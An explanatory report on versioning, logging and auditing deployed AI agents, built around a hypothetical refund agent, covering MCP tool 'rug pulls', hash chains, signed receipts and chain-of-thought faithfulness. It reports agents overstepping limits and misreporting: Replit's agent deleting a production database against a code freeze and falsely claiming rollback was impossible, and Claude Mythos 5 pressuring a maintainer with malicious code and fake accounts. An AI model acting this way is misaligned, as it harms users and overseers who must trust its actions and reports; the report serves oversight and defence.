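A provider may update its model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in formatting alone can cause such a drop, but it would still break any application that ran the output unmodified.

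Many model names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name `deepseek-chat` covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. They examined nine providers' public documents and interfaces. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented fixed snapshots that a customer could select, and two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently meant. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the provider's safety evaluation. Anyone who uses the model name in a trace to identify the release therefore has to trust the provider. More reliable identification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content.

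The shop should choose a fixed snapshot where it can, though this only delays change, because providers retire old models. The shop can also send the model a fixed set of test prompts every day and look for changes in the answers, as *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) recommends for hosted models. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. That seems excessive for an agent on a fixed snapshot, which the new version does not affect. It makes sense for an agent on an alias, though the shop may learn of the update only after the agent has used it.

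Many companies keep an agent's prompt instructions in a database or on a settings page, where staff can change "offer a refund if the parcel is lost" to "offer a refund if the parcel is late" without involving a programmer. Such an edit should create a new release, even if it looks trivial. Nubank gives instructions, procedures and tool descriptions separate version numbers so that a team can change and test one at a time.

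A tool can also change. New wording in its description or schema can alter when the agent calls it and with what arguments.

### A refund tool altered after approval

Suppose another company runs the server behind `issue_refund`. The shop approved the tool on 2 March, and the company changed it on 14 March. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| | Approved on 2 March | In use on 14 March |
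|---|---|---|
| Name and version | `issue_refund`, 1.0 | `issue_refund`, 1.0 |
| Description | Refund an order to the original card | Refund an order to the original card or to an account the customer names |
| Arguments | `order_id`, `amount`, `currency` | The same, plus an optional `pay_to` |
| Hash | `7f3a…c210` | `e19b…04d8` |

A thief who has taken over a customer's account can now ask for the $120 to go to a different bank account. The call fits the new schema, and the $200 rule permits it because the rule checks only the caller's role and the amount. With content capture off, the trace looks the same as one for an ordinary refund.

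*ETDI* (2025) calls this kind of malicious change a "rug pull". It explains that MCP clients typically do not recheck a tool's full definition after a user approves the tool. If the name and version stay the same, the client does not request approval again.

Comparing hashes reveals the change. When the shop approves the tool, software writes the definition in a standard form, with fields in a fixed order, and computes its hash with a function such as SHA-256. Any edit to that text produces a different hash. At the start of each run, the gateway fetches the current definition, hashes it the same way and compares the result with the release record. On 14 March, the current hash `e19b…04d8` does not match the approved hash `7f3a…c210`, so the gateway withholds the tool and alerts the agent's owner. If the shop recorded hashes in its traces but did not enforce the comparison, it can still search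 for every refund made under the altered definition.

The mismatch shows that the definition changed but not how, so the shop should store the approved text next to the hash. A corrected spelling mistake triggers the same alert as the new `pay_to` argument, and a person has to tell them apart. Comparing hashes also doesn't detect changes to the company's server code. If the company alters that code so that refunds go to store credit, the hash will still match as long as the description and schema stay the same.

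### Binding an agent's identity to its tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) builds the hash comparison into the agent's credentials. Each agent has a certificate, a digitally signed document that names its model and contains one hash covering all its tools. When the agent requests access to a protected resource, software checks the signatures, recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools, and denies access if the two hashes differ. The hash excludes conversations and memories, so the certificate stays valid through ordinary use. Adding a tool invalidates the certificate, and a person or organisation then has to authorise the agent again. Each entry in the system's log includes the model version and the tool hash.

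Zhou tested this on a group of five research agents that made real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, an altered tool and a substituted model. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute. Most of the attacks broke a property that the system checks directly, so the result shows that the checks work as designed, but not that they catch unforeseen attacks. The hash covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the name, version and schema of closed tools, so the system would miss a change to the refund company's server that left those three the same.

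For such cases Zhou proposes replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the outputs. How well this works depends on the model. In tests with randomness set to the minimum, repeated outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on 98.7% of characters on average, compared with 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different models matched on 11.4%, so a repeated output from Kimi K2.5 looks much like the output of a different model. Replay also requires access to the same model version, which the provider may have retired.

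Zhou argues further that no agent can maximise capability, performance and security at once. The paper's introduction says it proves this, but the body presents an informal observation with proof sketches and leaves the formal version to future work. The argument has three parts:

- If an agent's tools can run any program and somebody verifies everything it does, the only general method is to repeat the computation. Verification then costs at least as much as the work, so at most half the computing budget does anything useful.
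- If the tools are limited, a verifier can look up each result in a table of valid answers at almost no cost.
- If the tools can run any program and most of the budget goes to work, the verifier can check only a sample, and harmful behaviour can escape it.

This is a fair warning about tools such as a shell, but it proves less than it seems to. Repeating a computation confirms that the declared model produced the output, but not that the output was right, because a model that chose order A-1074 by mistake may well choose it again. Many useful checks also take far less computation than the work they check. One database query can confirm that exactly one refund exists on A-1047, however long the agent took to issue it. The third part relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe. A gateway can still refuse all refunds of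 $200 or more without predicting what the agent will do.

### Accepting an agent's claim that it has finished

An agent's reports still need checking after its release is approved. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which an agent may only propose that a task is complete. A separate verifier accepts the claim if it meets eleven conditions, and otherwise the system withholds it. The conditions include sufficient and up-to-date evidence, an owner for the task, and no known obstacles. The verifier can read the work but not change it, so that it cannot repair a faulty result and then approve its own repair.

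For the refund agent, the evidence could be a confirmation from the payment system. A reply of "refund issued" would not reach the customer without that confirmation.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verifications with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in acceptance. Nearly all of them came from tests, drills and other activity outside production:

| Source of the verification | Accepted | Blocked | Failed | No outcome recorded |
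|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and other non-production activity | 1,782 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Production | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The 99.5% is the share of checks that ended in acceptance, not the share of tasks that agents completed correctly. In production the verifier blocked almost half the claims, but 17 events are too few to estimate a rate, and the records contain only a generic reason for each block. Nguyen and Tran did not run the same tasks without the verifier, so they cannot show whether it improved results. They also could not calculate what share of all finished tasks went through it, although all four completed production tasks did. They present the work as a case study of an architecture and state most of these limits.

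The system's trace also lacked model identifiers, so an auditor could follow how the verifier reached a decision but could not tell which model version had done the work.

### Tracing and governance in one platform

*TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to combine tracing and governance in one product. Traccia collects OpenTelemetry spans from an agent and adds costs, signs of safety checks and the agent's declared risk level. A connected "Governance Hub" holds a register of agents, a queue where staff approve or reject flagged traces, and an incident log. Traccia can export these records as an evidence package with a hash and label each item with the relevant article of the EU AI Act.

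The paper follows an invented loan-approval assistant through this process. The developer registers it as high-risk, and a check in the application blocks attempts to manipulate the model. Traccia records the model call, and a reviewer's decision is filed with the trace. This is useful because the register, the approval and the trace are often in separate products, and somebody has to match them by hand.

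Naik and colleagues, most of whom work at Algen.AI, wrote about their own platform, Traccia, and did not measure how many violations it catches or misses. They describe the current system as mostly "observe and alert" and plan to add policies that actively block agents in a later version. For now, Traccia also leaves prompt versioning and pre-release evaluation to other products, so it covers registration, monitoring and incidents better than the decision to release.

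### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 test cases and a validator finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, because an agent with a higher rate would pass all 300 runs less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so 30 runs give a bound of about 10%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Zhou's 90 runs without a false alarm give a bound of 3.3% on the false-alarm rate. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

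At 10,000 refunds a month, a rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong refunds, so passing 300 tests may not be enough for full release. The bound also depends on how the team tests:

- The cases have to be independent. Thirty conversations run ten times each tell the team much less than 300 different ones.
- They have to be representative of real requests. If one request in 1,000 involves a hostile message, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none. The shop needs separate tests for such attacks, and cannot mix those results into the same bound.
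- The validator has to detect failures. If it misses half of them, the bound on the true rate is about 2%.
- The team cannot keep editing the prompt until the same 300 cases pass, because the prompt may then fit those cases and not others. The final test needs new ones.

The bound applies to one release and one mix of requests. If the provider updates the model, somebody edits the prompt, or a tool's description changes, the 300 runs tested a different agent from the one now in use. The bound also no longer applies if customers' requests change, for example when the shop starts selling in a new country or word spreads of a trick for getting refunds. In either case, the shop has to test again on current cases. *RADE* recommends both a permanent set of tests, which shows whether old behaviour has changed, and a fresh set that reflects new conditions.

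## Can a decision be reconstructed from the record?

Suppose a customer writes in June that the March refund on order A-1047 should have been $150, not $120. The shop has since replaced the version of the agent that handled the request, and the model has no memory of it, so staff can rely only on records. Reconstructing the decision means using those records to work out what the agent did, for whom and under which rules. It does not require running the model again, which might produce a different answer.

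Staff can rely on the record only if it meets three requirements:

- It holds the needed facts. An entry that reads "refund issued", with no amount, can't settle a dispute over $30.
- Nothing is missing. If the agent paid the other $30 in a second refund that no software logged, the record wrongly supports the customer.
- Nobody has altered it since the harness or gateway wrote it.

A log can meet any one of these and fail the others. Most tracing products mainly collect facts, and an organisation usually has to arrange the other two itself.

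### Seven properties of a decision

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, lists seven things an investigator needs to recover. The right-hand column applies them to the refund.

| Property | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The information the agent acted on | The customer's message and the order record |
| Policy basis | The rule applied to the action | The $200 limit, in the version then in force |
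| Operator identity | The person or account behind the action | The signed-in customer and the shop's agent |
| Authorisation | The scope within which the agent could act | The role `refund-agent`, which may call `issue_refund` |
| Reasoning | The model's deliberation before the action | Why the model chose to refund $120 |
| Output action | What the agent did | The call to `issue_refund` with its arguments |
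| Resulting state | What was true afterwards | One refund of $120 in the payment system |

Solozobov, an independent researcher, ran an open-source program on one example trace in each of six vendor formats. The program sorts the entries by time, groups them into decisions and classifies each property. In the table, "full" means the evidence is present and complete, "partial" means it is split or incomplete, and "none" means the trace has no entry of the right kind. "Hidden" means the information exists but outsiders cannot inspect it. LangSmith is a tracing product from the company behind LangChain. The OpenTelemetry column also covers Google's Vertex Agent Engine, which exports traces in that format.

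| Property | AWS Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis | Full | Full | None | Full | None | None |
| Operator identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Authorisation | Full | Full | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Reasoning | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
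| Output action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Resulting state | Full | None | Full | Full | None | Partial |
| Score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The score gives 1 point for "full", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 for the rest, and divides the total by seven. For MCP that is (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 7 = 3/7, or 42.9%. No format received points for reasoning, so the highest score was 6/7 (85.7%), reached by the AWS and OpenAI examples, which contained everything else in full.

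The OpenTelemetry and MCP examples have the same score but different gaps. With the OpenTelemetry trace, the shop could tell who was behind the refund but not what the agent was allowed to do or whether the refund went through. The MCP trace shows the authorisation and part of the result, but not the person or account. A buyer should therefore compare tracing products row by row instead of by total score. Solozobov attributes the OpenTelemetry gaps to conventions that don't require these governance fields, and the MCP gaps to a format that records single messages instead of the steps of a decision.

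The scores in the reasoning row seem to follow largely from the definition of reasoning. Solozobov counts only the model's own deliberation, so AWS's step-by-step trace events, which show routing and tool choice, get no credit. The policy row is more informative because the six formats split evenly. The three that scored "full" had an entry naming the rule next to the action, while readers of the other three had to infer the rule.

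### One example per format

Each column is based on a single trace, written by hand to demonstrate the program, with made-up identifiers and times. The AWS example happens to include a safety check that names a policy, `refund-policy-v3`. Without that line, the AWS cell for policy basis would change from "full" to "none", and the AWS score would fall to 71.4%. A company's own AWS traces could score higher or lower, depending on what its engineers record and what they remove for privacy.

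Solozobov also created the list of properties and the program, and was the only person to classify the results. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same table, but that doesn't show that the categories are right. People can agree on what a trace contains and still disagree on how to classify it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators working separately agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value a model had carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 cases on whether the event counted as a "quiet replacement". Their agreement on that label scored 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

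The study also reports in its text that three properties were absent from at least one format, but its table shows four: policy basis, operator identity, authorisation and resulting state.

One example is enough to support the study's main argument, that an organisation can have a trace and still be unable to recover the rule behind an action. It isn't enough to rank vendors, which Solozobov does not try to do. Solozobov promises a larger benchmark with two annotators and 20 to 50 real production traces per format, but it does not appear to have been published yet.

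For comparison, Solozobov scored his own design, which stores the release record, the permission decision and the action together. It reached 85.7%, with a scripted stand-in for the model that produced no reasoning. This suggests that the other six properties can all be recorded if someone plans for it, though the program needed a custom configuration to read the format.

### The Replit database deletion

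The study's other comparison case is a real incident from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing (a code freeze), but it deleted a live production database holding 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had not realised that Replit at that time used the same database for development and for the live application.

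In screenshots that Lemkin posted, as quoted in heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It also acknowledged an instruction in the project's `replit.md` file to make no changes without explicit permission.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, had stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

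Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". In the post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he called this unacceptable. He also announced that Replit was separating development databases from production ones.

#### What became public

The public accounts agree that the agent deleted live data and that Lemkin got it back. They are much weaker on how it happened.

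The only source for the command is the agent's own account, and the agent was wrong about the rollback in the same conversation. `npm run` starts whatever script the project has stored under the given name, so `db:push` doesn't show which instructions reached the database. The order of events is also odd, because if the database already appeared empty before the agent ran the command, either an earlier action had emptied it or a query had failed and the data was still there. A log from the database would settle this, but none is public.

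Solozobov's reconstruction has a tool call with a different command, `DROP DATABASE`, which deletes an entire database. It cites OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) as the source. That page is a short AI-generated summary that names no command. It also reports "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The study still scores the output action as "full" because the score depends only on whether the reconstructed record has an entry of the right kind, even if that entry is false.

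With the other public accounts included, the seven properties look like this:

| Property | What the public accounts contain | Solozobov | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Some of Lemkin's messages, but not the full conversation or the query result that looked empty | Partial | Partial |
| Policy basis | The written instruction to make no changes, but no sign of software enforcing it | None | Partial |
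| Operator identity | Lemkin, using Replit's agent | Full | Full |
| Authorisation | The agent could reach live data, but its exact permissions are unknown | None | Partial |
| Reasoning | Only text the agent wrote afterwards | Hidden | Hidden |
| Output action | A deletion, confirmed by Replit; the command only from the agent | Full | Partial |
| Resulting state | Counts of deleted records and a successful rollback, but no check that every record returned | Partial | Partial |

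The right-hand column adds up to 3.5 out of 7, or 50%, compared with 42.9% in the study. Another reader could reasonably score several rows differently, which is one reason to distrust the total. Another is that three of the seven classifications changed even though the two totals are close.

Accounts differ even on simple facts. SaaStr connects Lemkin's eleven all-caps warnings with the code freeze, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin on the warnings right after describing a different error, in which the agent created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The OECD summary says the agent made up data to cover up the deletion, whereas The Register reports fake data and fake reports before the deletion. LatestLY dates Lemkin's post about the rollback 18 July and The Register dates it 19 July, possibly only because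 of time zones. A trace with timestamps in one stated time zone would remove such doubts.

#### What Replit held internally

Replit very probably had better evidence than the public did. According to Replit's documentation, a checkpoint is a saved state of a project that users can return to, and it includes the project's files, the complete conversation, the agent's stored memory and the database contents. Neon, a database company whose technology Replit uses for this feature, describes how a user can open a checkpoint from three days earlier with the data, code and agent's memory as they were then.

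Replit's engineers could have used such checkpoints to read the script behind `db:push`, follow the conversation and compare the database before and after. These pages do not mention a log of every command, the credentials used for each one or the exact input to the model. A checkpoint also records only a single moment, so if the agent ran five commands between two checkpoints, comparing them would show the combined effect but not which command did the damage.

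According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit apparently didn't yet have a full account on 20 July. The company doesn't seem to have published one since. Outsiders can't tell how many of the seven properties Replit's own records would cover, and a low score for the public accounts isn't evidence that its logging was poor.

### Missing entries

The Replit case shows why an agent's account of its actions can't serve as a log. The account can leave things out or include things that never happened, like the fabricated refunds and bookings described earlier. The harness, the gateway and the database can each write an entry whenever they handle a call, without relying on the model. If the refund agent succeeds on its second try, its reply to the customer will probably mention one refund, while the payment company's log will contain two requests.

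Infrastructure can leave things out too. In July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, sometimes returned information from a file without the access appearing in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives this timeline:

- Korman found the fault on 4 July and reported it to Microsoft.
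- On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that Korman could publish from the 18th.
- On 14 August, Microsoft said in a call that it did not plan to tell customers.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" but gave it no number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because customers did not have to install the fix. Korman objected that customers needed to know their logs could be incomplete, because some rely on them in lawsuits or to meet health-privacy rules. His objection seems right, because the fix protects later records but can't restore the missing ones. A customer who never hears of the fault will read a gap from early 2025 as proof that nobody opened the file.

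Pistachio's article says that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already reported the fault a year earlier. On 22 August 2025, Tony Redmond wrote in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the records again contained details of the files Copilot had consulted. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1218* but describes most of it as reported or alleged.

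Records of how agents were managed had a similar gap. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These actions concerned how agents were shared, published and logged, and how users signed in to them. An investigator might then have a full trace of an agent's calls but no record of who published it or changed its settings.

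#### How to find a gap

Testing whether a log is complete requires outside information, because a log with missing entries can still look complete. The daily comparison of the payment system's refunds with the gateway's log is one such test, and it works because the payment system keeps its own record of refunds. Reading a file usually leaves no second record, so a missing entry for a read is much harder to notice than one for a payment.

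Numbering calls can help reveal missing log entries if a system other than the harness assigns the numbers. Suppose the gateway numbers calls consecutively and the harness records each number in its log. If the log skips from 5,117 to 5,119, somebody should look for call 5,118. If the harness instead numbers entries as it writes them, a call it never logs leaves no gap in the sequence.

The shop can also carry out known test actions and check that each one appears in the log. Korman found the Copilot fault in much this way, while triggering log entries to test a Pistachio product. If a log loses a random 2% of events, the chance that 150 test actions all appear is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the test would expose the fault about 95% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if the log loses entries only under particular conditions, because the test may never create those conditions. Test actions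 should therefore vary in the same ways as real requests.

### Altered entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the software computes the new entry's hash from both parts:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the same kind that exposed the altered tool definition. Here is a chain for the refund, with invented and shortened hashes:

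| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:02, `lookup_order`, A-1047 | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 14:02:04, `issue_refund`, A-1047, 120 USD | 3f9a | b71c |
| 3 | 14:02:07, reply to customer: "$120 refunded" | b71c | 52e8 |

Suppose somebody with access to the log changes 120 to 150 in entry 2. When the auditor's software recomputes the hash of that entry, it gets e04d instead of b71c, which reveals the edit. If the person also replaces b71c with e04d, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists b71c as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain at entry 3. Signing each entry separately would expose the edit but not the deletion, because the remaining signatures would all be valid.

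A more careful forger recomputes every hash from the edit onwards. Entry 3 then gets a new hash, say 9ac6, and the chain is consistent again. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original last hash, 52e8, kept where the forger cannot reach it. The shop could send the latest hash to its auditor every hour, which costs almost nothing and reveals no customer data.

Removing the end of the chain is easier still. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still fit together, and the run appears to have stopped after the refund. If they also delete entry 2, the agent appears only to have looked up an order. The auditor's copy of 52e8 would expose either deletion, but entries written since the last hourly copy have no such protection. For large payments, it may be worth sending the auditor the hash after every call.

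An entry that was false when it was written causes no mismatch. Suppose the harness logs a $120 refund as it sends the request, but a fault in the refund tool adds a delivery fee and the payment company pays $150. The chain then preserves the wrong amount. A refund that the harness never logs also causes no mismatch, because the next entry follows the last one that exists. A valid chain with a trusted last hash shows that the log has not changed since that hash was copied. Checking whether the log was accurate in the first place requires comparing it with the payment system's records.

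### Signed tool receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, applies signatures to a different problem, an agent that misreports what its tools did. In Basu's system, NABAOS, the harness issues a receipt for every tool call. A receipt for the refund could look like this, again with invented values:

```
id:            r-5521
tool_name:     issue_refund
input_hash:    91d0...
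output_hash:   c3e7...
result_count:  1
facts:         amount 120, currency USD, confirmation RF-3308
timestamp_ms:  1772546524000
duration_ms:   850
signature:     HMAC(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms)
```

An HMAC is a code that software computes from a text and a secret key. Producing a valid one requires the key. The harness has the key and the model doesn't, so the model can write "r-9999" in its reply but cannot create a valid receipt with that number.

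The harness gives the model the tool's result and the receipt's identifier. The model writes its reply and labels each claim with a receipt and a type, such as direct tool output, inference, outside source or absence of results. Basu takes these types from the classification of sources of knowledge in the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. Software then compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how well supported the reply is. For example, the claim "I refunded $120" must match a receipt for `issue_refund` with an amount of 120. "You seem unhappy with the delivery" is an inference, so the software checks only that the message it is based on exists.

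Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. 600 were clean, and the other 1,200 each contained one of six kinds of inserted error, 200 for each kind.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's result | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
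| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of clean scenarios and a delay of about 12 milliseconds. But the rates for the six kinds average 87%, which should be the overall figure because each kind has the same number of scenarios. By either figure, receipts did much better than the next best method, a small trained classifier that detected 68% with false alarms on 10%.

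These rates don't measure how many alarms would be genuine in practice, because two thirds of the test scenarios contained errors. If 1% of 10,000 replies were false, the system would, at the measured rates, flag 87 of the 100 false replies and 396 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be correct. If 6% of replies were false, roughly the rate Advani found in simulated customer service, 58% of alarms would be correct. Basu also notes that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones.

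The system depends partly on the model labelling its claims as instructed. Models did this in 85% to 92% of replies, depending on the model, and the software treats unlabelled replies as unsupported. If a model consistently labelled its guesses as tool output, the software could accept some of them. An invented refund would be easier to catch, because the software can compare a claimed call with the receipts whether or not the reply has labels.

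According to the text, changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula covers neither the count nor the extracted facts. Someone who can edit stored receipts could change the refund from 120 to 150 in `facts` without breaking the signature. The hash of the output would still expose the change if the shop had kept the original output. Signing every field would be a simple fix.

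A valid receipt also doesn't show whether the call was a good idea. If the agent refunds order A-1074 by mistake, the harness still issues a genuine receipt. If the payment company's system returns false data, the receipt will match the false data. Basu found that claims rated "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and that most of the incorrect ones came from errors in the tools' output.

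Basu prefers receipts to zero-knowledge proofs, which can show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output without repeating the computation. These proofs take minutes per query, and they don't show that the output is true. Basu's preference makes sense for the refund dispute, because the customer cares whether the money moved, not which model wrote the reply.

The harness's receipts protect the shop against its agent's mistakes, but they don't stop the shop from deceiving a customer. An HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, and the shop could issue itself a receipt for a refund it never paid. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call attest the receipt instead. In the refund case, that service would be the payment company, which has no obvious reason to invent a refund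 for the shop. Its receipt could establish that $120 went to the customer's card, but the shop's own log would still have to supply the customer's message and the $200 rule, which the payment company never saw.

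## Does a trace explain why an agent acted?

Suppose a customer asked for a refund on order A-1047 and the agent refunded A-1074 instead. Both orders belong to the customer and cost $120, which is below the $200 limit, so the call passed every permission check. The shop has a complete, unaltered trace, recorded with content capture on. The customer's question, "Why did this happen?", can mean three things.

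| Kind of answer | Question | What the trace supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | What happened, and in what order? | `lookup_order` returned both orders, the model called `issue_refund` with A-1074, and the payment system paid $120 |
| Cause | What would have had to differ for the agent to refund A-1047? | Only candidates, such as the order of the list or an older message that mentions A-1074 |
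| Justification | Was the refund right under the shop's rules? | The customer's request and the arguments, which don't match, and the rule if the gateway recorded it |

The shop can tell whether the refund was justified without knowing why the model made it. The customer named A-1047, so refunding A-1074 was wrong whatever the cause. An action can also be right for a bad reason. If the model always picks the first order in a list and A-1047 happens to come first, the customer gets the right refund, and nobody investigates until the list is sorted differently and the model refunds the wrong order.

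The customer mostly needs the justification and the money. The developer needs the cause, because otherwise any fix is a guess.

### The argument that traces explain

AlSayyad and colleagues conclude that logs like AgentTrace's enable "reliable failure attribution". They don't test this or spell out the argument behind it, but it presumably goes like this:

1. The trace holds everything the model saw before it acted.
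2. The model's reasoning text shows which parts of that input moved it.
3. A reader can go through the steps and find the one that mattered.

If all three were true, reading the trace would be enough to find the cause.

### Does the trace hold everything the model saw?

A trace comes close to explaining why an agent acted if the harness stores the exact input to every model call. It doesn't include what the model learned in training, which may be part of the cause.

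Summaries are easier to overlook. In a long run, the harness often replaces older messages with a summary to save space, a step engineers call compaction. The model then works from the summary, so somebody who reads the full conversation afterwards will see facts that the model no longer had.

Summaries played a part in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) notes that the summary of the model's earlier work used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real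 people and systems. An investigator who had every web page the agent visited but not that summary would not have known what description the model was working from.

A complete record of the input also does not show which part of it mattered. The Exgentic example mentioned earlier had 113,467 input tokens and 38 output tokens. The argument relies on the reasoning text to point the reader to the right part of the input.

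### Does reasoning text show what moved the model?

To test this, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and care are not evidence that an explanation is complete.

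*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen inside the model in such a case. The model received a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Measurements of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

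*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful (2025)* tested models on standard benchmarks, without artificial hints, and still found reasoning texts that did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. Models trained to reason at length had this problem less often, but they still had it.

Newer results vary a lot by model. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that they mentioned influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The scoring method also affects such rates. In earlier work by Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

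#### Information that arrives through a tool

These tests put the hint in the prompt, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and put the same clue about the user's views either in the user's message or in a tool's result. A reasoning text passed only if it recorded a decision to fit the answer to those views, not if it merely mentioned them.

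All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model follows a clue silently:

silent share = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose text records the decision)

For example, if half the answers follow the clue and the text records it in 40% of those, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results on every model.

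Instructing models to attribute each piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer narrowed the difference on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because silent cases with user messages increased, which is not much of an improvement.

Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and pick out the answers that followed a clue. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding the reasoning text to the rest of the transcript raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue came from the user, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better with the reasoning text in both cases.

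The study is about opinions, not payments, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it. It still gives reason to doubt the reasoning text in the refund case, because the list of orders arrived through a tool, and reasoning text seems to be least informative about the influence of information that arrives that way.

#### The case for reading it anyway

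Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can omit a hint and still describe reasoning that helped to produce the answer. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. They replaced each text that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer then changed, the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% for one model and hint type.

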